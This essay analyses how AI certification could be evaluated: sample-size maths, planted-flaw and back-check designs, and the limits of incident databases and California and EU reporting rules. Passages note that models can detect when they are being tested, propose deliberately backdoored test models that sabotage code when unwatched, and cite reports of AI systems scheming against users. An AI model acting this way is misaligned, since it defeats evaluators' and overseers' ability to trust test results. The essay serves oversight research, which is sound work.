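No single feature distinguishes the certification schemes that improved safety from those that didn't. Crash tests are accurate in large part because they resemble real crashes. But OHSAS 18001 seems to have prevented injuries without testing any machines. Accredited hospitals had little measurable advantage, even though inspectors arrived unannounced and could watch staff at work.

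Frequent outcomes appear in nearly every row, including the bad ones, so they are not enough either. Someone also has to act on them. IIHS and TRUSTe both had the information they needed to discover that their approval meant less than people thought. IIHS compared its ratings with deaths and introduced a harder test. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints in about three years and, according to Edelman, decided that none of them required any member to change anything.

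The products also differ in how easily they can change after assessment. A car's steel pillars stay the same after the test, but a website's owner can add spyware in an afternoon. PIP's documents described a product that had not changed, which made the undeclared gel harder to spot.

If hospitals are a guide, unannounced checks may help only while they last. Nothing in Barnett and colleagues' result suggests that hospitals kept up the extra care in the month after inspectors left. Gujarat's surprise back-checks were part of a reform that worked, but that reform also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

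The cases provide almost no evidence on whether making certifiers liable works, because none in the table combines clear liability for the certifier with good outcomes. Edelman suggests holding certifiers like TRUSTe liable for negligence. TRUSTe told users not to rely on its seal, which is unlikely to have encouraged it to be diligent.

Who pays the certifier could also explain the pattern. Insurers fund IIHS and save money when people survive crashes, whereas hospitals and websites paid the bodies that approved them, as bond issuers paid the rating agencies. OHSAS 18001 doesn't fit this explanation well, because certified companies normally pay their certifiers too. Many other explanations would fit the cases equally well, because five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations and six hand-picked cases can cover at most six.

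### Which of these features AI evaluation has

Some AI evaluations, such as OpenAI's simulated conversations and hacking exercises on simulated networks, closely resemble the situations where harm would occur. Written biology questions resemble them much less, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

Everyday faults such as invented facts are common, so developers could expose a bad test for them within weeks by checking its results against their records. Catastrophes are rare, so a poor test for dangerous biological knowledge could stay in use for years without any event revealing its flaws.

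AI most obviously lacks stability. Chatbots are updated frequently, so they resemble websites more than cars. The crash-test comparison also fails because AI models, like Volkswagen's emissions software, can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which a car in a crash test can't do.

A surprise check on an AI system requires that the developer doesn't expect it and the model can't detect it. Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission, which makes it hard to surprise the developer. The extra assessments that officials could order under the FRONTIER Act might do so, but the model could still detect that it was being tested.

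Liability is weaker still, because the FRONTIER Act offers licensed evaluators broad immunity and California's laws don't settle what an evaluator owes to people outside its contract. AIUC has more reason to care about mistakes because, as an insurer, it could have to pay for some of them. That makes it a little like IIHS, though IIHS doesn't sell its ratings to carmakers.

The web seals are a useful warning for a market with thousands of small AI products, where a questionable company can buy a badge that customers don't understand. They are a poor guide to frontier models, which come from a few well-known developers who could not choose whether to apply under a compulsory scheme. Adverse selection would therefore matter less, but there would be too few companies to repeat the statistical comparison that exposed the problem with TRUSTe.

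The PIP case is more like AI certification than it looks, even if most AI developers are honest. A certifier that examines documents and a sample supplied by the developer can't be sure that customers get the same product. Part of this is easy to check with software. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the model weights it tested, and an inspector could later visit the company and compare it with the weights on its servers. That would catch a swapped model, but not a change to its instructions, tools or filters.

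## How could anyone measure whether AI certification reduces harm?

Researchers could link crash ratings to survival because thousands of drivers have serious crashes. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, so a study comparing incident rates among certified and uncertified systems could take so long that most of the systems would be retired before it ended. Smaller studies can test one or two of the conditions that must hold for certification to lower risk, and some could begin before California designates its first IVO.

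### The size of a direct comparison

Suppose 5% of uncertified AI systems have a serious incident each year, and certification cuts this to 2.5%. To detect the difference, a study has to follow this many systems for a year in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two incident rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power). With these rates,

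$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475+0.0244)}{0.025^2} \approx 900$$

Stanford's AI Index counted 95 notable models in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. If half of each year's models had certificates and every model stayed in use for one year, collecting the 1,800 system-years would take 19 years. Many notable models are not frontier models, and if only 20 a year were, a study limited to frontier models would take 90 years.

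Rarer incidents make the problem much worse:

| Yearly rate without certification | Yearly rate with certification | System-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

The expected total is about 60 to 70 incidents in every row, so the number of incidents matters more than the number of systems.

The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents. Products built on the same model can also share its flaws. With ten products per model and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the certification study would need 1.9 times as many systems, or about 1,700 in each group.

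#### A year without incidents

Now suppose a scheme certifies 30 systems and none has a serious incident in its first year. The highest yearly rate $p$ that is still compatible with this, at the 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$$

which gives $p = 9.5\%$. Dividing three by the number of systems is a quick approximation, and gives 10%. If certification did nothing and the true rate were still 5%, the scheme would have a clean first year about 21% of the time. It would need 59 certified systems without an incident just to rule out a rate of 5%.

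### Planting flaws in test models

Engineers could build a planted-flaw test by training copies of an open model to leak personal data after a certain phrase, or to sabotage code when nobody seems to be watching. They would mix these with copies without planted flaws, label every copy with a code, and send the same set to every evaluator on the list.

Suppose an evaluator gets 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones. It catches 16 of the flawed ones and wrongly fails two of the sound ones. At the same rates, in the earlier market of 20 flawed systems and 80 sound ones, it would pass 4 flawed and 72 sound ones, so about 5% of the certified systems would be flawed. The test needs sound models because an evaluator that failed everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

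Twenty flawed models give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. A rate of 16 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. Using about 60 flawed models would narrow the interval to around ten percentage points either way.

This design tests evaluators' competence and, partly, whether the approved tests can detect the hazard. The results will be too favourable if the planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, or if evaluators take more care because they know they are being tested. Evaluators may also get better at finding only the kinds of flaw that regulators tend to plant.

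A regulator could test auditors' honesty by having a small company pose as a customer, pay the usual fee, and ask for a certificate for a flawed product. An ordinary exam cannot test honesty because the auditor has no client to please. The undercover test would work for auditors of hiring software or customer-service agents, but nobody can pretend to be a new frontier developer.

Someone independent has to build the models and keep them secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, based on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It also recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality. Developers should not control that money, since they might prefer easy exams.

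### Blind back-checks

Back-checks use real evaluations instead of staged ones. The regulator should pick completed jobs at random, without warning the first evaluator or showing the second one the original result. If the developer has kept a copy of the certified version, the second evaluator can make three comparisons:

| What the second evaluator runs | What a large gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The same test on the certified version | Error or dishonesty by the first evaluator |
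| A different test of the same hazard on the certified version | At least one of the tests measures the hazard badly |
| The same test on the product now in use | The product has changed since certification |

The comparisons therefore cover the evaluator, the test, and the match between the tested and deployed systems. A gap counts as large only if it exceeds the test's normal variation between runs.

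Two evaluators can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the first finds eight serious flaws, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the flaws known to the first. If it finds half of all flaws, the total is

$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

Suppose two evaluators have found ten flaws between them, and the overlap between their lists implies a total of about twelve. About two flaws then remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both evaluators use the same methods, because they will tend to find the same flaws. If their lists were identical, the estimate of remaining flaws would be zero, even if the approved test missed many.

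### Forecasts recorded before release

To learn whether a test predicts harm, evaluators should record their predictions and have someone else check them later. OpenAI has done this for everyday misbehaviour by ChatGPT. An approved list could require a dated forecast with every evaluation, such as "between 10 and 30 successful jailbreaks per million conversations in the first three months". A third party would hold the forecast until the count was ready.

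Scores barely distinguish good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 2.5% of systems have a serious incident, an evaluator who always says 0% gets an average penalty of 0.0250, and one who always says 2.5% gets 0.0244. Telling them apart would take a large number of systems, so evaluators should also forecast common outcomes.

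A correct forecast can also look wrong because the developer acted on it. If an evaluator predicts that an agent will leak passwords and the developer fixes the flaw before release, no passwords leak. The forecast therefore has to apply to the version tested, and researchers need to know what changed before release. Developers can cause a similar bias by withholding the systems with the worst results. Scores then vary less among the released systems, so the test will seem to predict harm less well than it does.

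### Staggered starts and random assignment

None of these designs shows whether certification reduces harm overall. To measure that, researchers need a comparison group of similar systems without certificates, which a regulator could create by phasing in the requirement. For example, if 400 customer-service agents needed certification, the regulator could require it for another 100, chosen at random, every six months. Until the last group was certified, researchers could compare harm from the certified agents with harm from those still waiting.

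A staggered start tests all four conditions together, so a disappointing result doesn't show which one failed. Developers may also fix their products before their turn comes, which would make certification look less effective than it is.

Frontier models are harder to study this way because developers usually release the same model in many places. If California's rules led OpenAI to fix a flaw, users in Texas would benefit too, and a comparison of the two states might show no difference. Differences in reporting rules would further complicate comparisons. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California and the EU vary their deadlines with severity.

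California will have a staggered start of its own, since auditors can join the registry 13 months before unregistered auditing becomes illegal. But auditors will choose when to join, so the early ones may be more careful. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to judge how much such differences could matter. If one group has $RR$ times the risk of the other, a hidden factor that explains the whole gap must be associated with both group membership and harm by a ratio of at least

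$$RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

If certified developers had half the incident rate of uncertified ones, a third factor could explain the whole difference if it were associated with both certification and incidents by a factor of about 3.4. A developer with a serious safety team could plausibly be 3.4 times as likely to seek a certificate and have less than a third of the incidents, so without randomisation an apparent halving of harm would be weak evidence that certification reduces it.

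Regulators can also assign evaluators to systems at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Suppose some evaluators refuse certificates to 30% of systems and others to 10%. Random assignment would give both groups similar systems to assess. If the systems sent to the strict evaluators then had fewer incidents, the strictness probably reduced harm, which would mean the strict evaluators found real flaws and someone acted on them.

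Researchers would have to count every system under the evaluator it was assigned, including systems that were refused a certificate and those whose developers withdrew. Otherwise, the results would omit developers that withdrew to avoid a strict evaluator, making strictness look better than it was. The design also compares strict certification with lenient certification rather than with no certification. It is better suited to the many small products that AB 1405's auditors could cover than to the handful of frontier developers.

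### Counting near misses

Because the ability of these studies to detect an effect depends more on the number of incidents than on the number of systems, researchers could count less severe incidents. If 30% of uncertified systems had a near miss each year and certification cut that to 15%, a study would need about 120 systems in each group instead of 900. At 95 models a year, reaching the total of 240 would take two and a half years.

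*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* splits the probability of harm into the probability that a system fails, $P(F)$, and the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, $P(H \mid F, A)$. A near miss is a failure that someone catches before the system acts on it. An incident database records mainly the failures that nobody caught, so a fall in recorded incidents could mean either that the system fails less often or that people catch more of its failures. According to the paper, aviation has a mature confidential reporting system, but those in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised.

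Near misses can test whether the evaluation measures the hazard and whether developers act on it, but only if they have the same causes as serious harm. If an agent often tries to delete the wrong file, we may learn something about the risk of an agent wiping a hospital's records, but probably little about whether a model could help design a virus. Developers could also suppress near misses without making disasters less likely, much as doctors suppressed irregular heartbeats without saving lives.

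The people who log near misses can also bias the results, because a developer that fears losing its certificate may stop recording them and a conscientious one may start recording far more.

### What incident databases miss

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 a month over a longer period, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD average is about ten times the AI Incident Database's rate, so how dangerous AI seems would depend largely on which database was used.

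According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), both draw on news articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an incident and a public database:

1. Someone has to be able to detect the harm.
2. Someone has to recognise it as an AI failure.
3. A record has to exist and survive.
4. The database has to pick up that record.

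If each of the four filters lets through half of the incidents that reach it, only about 6% of all incidents end up in the database, and those are unlikely to be typical. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in English has a good chance of being recorded. But *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that a gradual harm, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produces a single event to report.

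These gaps could make certified developers look worse than uncertified ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. If big developers get certificates first, journalists will keep reporting their failures while missing similar ones at obscure companies.

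Developers' own logs would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected reports on the social network X of AI systems apparently scheming against their users. It concluded that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that nobody can tell by how much without developers' monitoring data.

Unreported incidents can make it impossible to tell whether certification works. Suppose the recorded incident rate is 5% among uncertified systems and 2.5% among certified ones, but up to half of the incidents in either group go unreported. The true rate could then be 5% to 10% for uncertified systems and 2.5% to 5% for certified ones, so certification might have cut incidents by as much as three-quarters or had no effect.

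### Why better evaluation can raise the count

A successful certification scheme could make recorded incidents go up. Start with 100 serious incidents a year and four filters that each let half through, so that about six incidents reach the database. Certification then halves the true number to 50. But certified developers also have to monitor their systems and investigate failures, which raises the first two filters to 90%. The database now receives

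$$50 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 10$$

Harm has fallen by half, but the number of recorded incidents has risen by about 60%. A newspaper could accurately report that recorded AI incidents had risen sharply since certification began.

Companies' own figures have the same weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that figures such as Anthropic's counts of banned accounts partly reflect how much a company invests in detection. Media attention also raises the counts in incident databases, because more incidents get reported when AI is in the news. But journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, underreporting probably outweighs the other biases.

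A regulator could measure detection separately from harm by inserting fake incidents into developers' logs and counting how many their monitors catch. If the monitors catch 90% of the fake incidents and record 18 real ones, the true number of real incidents is about 20, assuming the fake ones are as hard to spot. The regulator could also have one outside team monitor certified and uncertified systems in the same way, starting a year before certification begins.

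### Mandatory reports in California and Europe

Legal reporting duties should fill some of the gaps, but California's current rules cover very little. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Other break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed also fell outside the law.

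The reports that do arrive will be hard for researchers to use. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) requires the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It does not require the model version, the evaluator, or the number of users. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly summary that starts in 2027 will contain only anonymised totals.

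The November proposals would widen the reporting duty. OpenAI also wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would cover the events SB 53 missed and perhaps some near misses.

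The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of several harms. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a voluntary code under which those developers should also track relevant information throughout a model's life.

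The reports on high-risk systems may be more useful for studying certification. The same reporting duty will cover systems certified by notified bodies and systems assessed by their own developers, so differences in reporting rules would not distort a comparison between them. But the systems in the two groups do different jobs, and researchers would have to find similar ones in each group to compare.

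### What an approved list should publish

Most of these studies require researchers to connect an evaluator, a system and an outcome. The table lists the information they need and what three California laws (AB 1405, SB 813 and SB 53) will provide.

| Information | Why researchers need it | What California will have |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's identity and status | To compare evaluators | Public registry, with a number for each auditor |
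| Every system evaluated, with its version, date and result, including failures | To identify certified systems and detect selective reporting | Reports go to the client, not the state |
| Test version, number of runs, pass mark and score | To repeat the evaluation | Summaries of IVOs' methods, but no required list of scores |
| Forecast of outcomes in use | To test prediction | Nothing |
| Flaws found and the developer's response | To see whether developers act | Flaws and suggested fixes in the client's report |
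| Who chose and paid the evaluator | To study conflicts of interest | Changes in an IVO's funding, but not who paid for each job |
| Results of planted-flaw tests and back-checks | To measure errors | Nothing |
| Amount of use | To calculate rates | Nothing |
| Incidents and near misses for each system | To measure harm | Confidential reports of the most serious incidents only |

SB 53 partly fills the second row for frontier models. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for each new or substantially modified model and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Researchers could use these summaries to build a rough list of who evaluated which model, although the law doesn't expressly require developers to name the evaluators.

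Comparing incident counts can be misleading without adjusting for how much each agent is used. A certified agent with ten incidents in 10 million hours of work has one-fifth the incident rate of an uncertified agent with five incidents in 1 million hours, even though it has twice as many incidents.

California could close several of these gaps without publishing trade secrets. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services share incident reports with appropriate state agencies, which could include the Government Operations Agency, which keeps the registry. If that agency also had the audit reports, its staff could match them to the incidents and publish only the totals. The November proposals would help, because they would require licensed IVOs to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. For frontier models,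 though, even totals might identify a company, because so few developers are covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known developers that met the law's definition of a frontier developer in January 2026.

AB 1405's ten-year retention rule will at least preserve some of the evidence, but the agency can obtain auditors' files only when it investigates a complaint. If legislators let approved researchers read these files in confidence, the researchers could compare old audits with what the systems later did.
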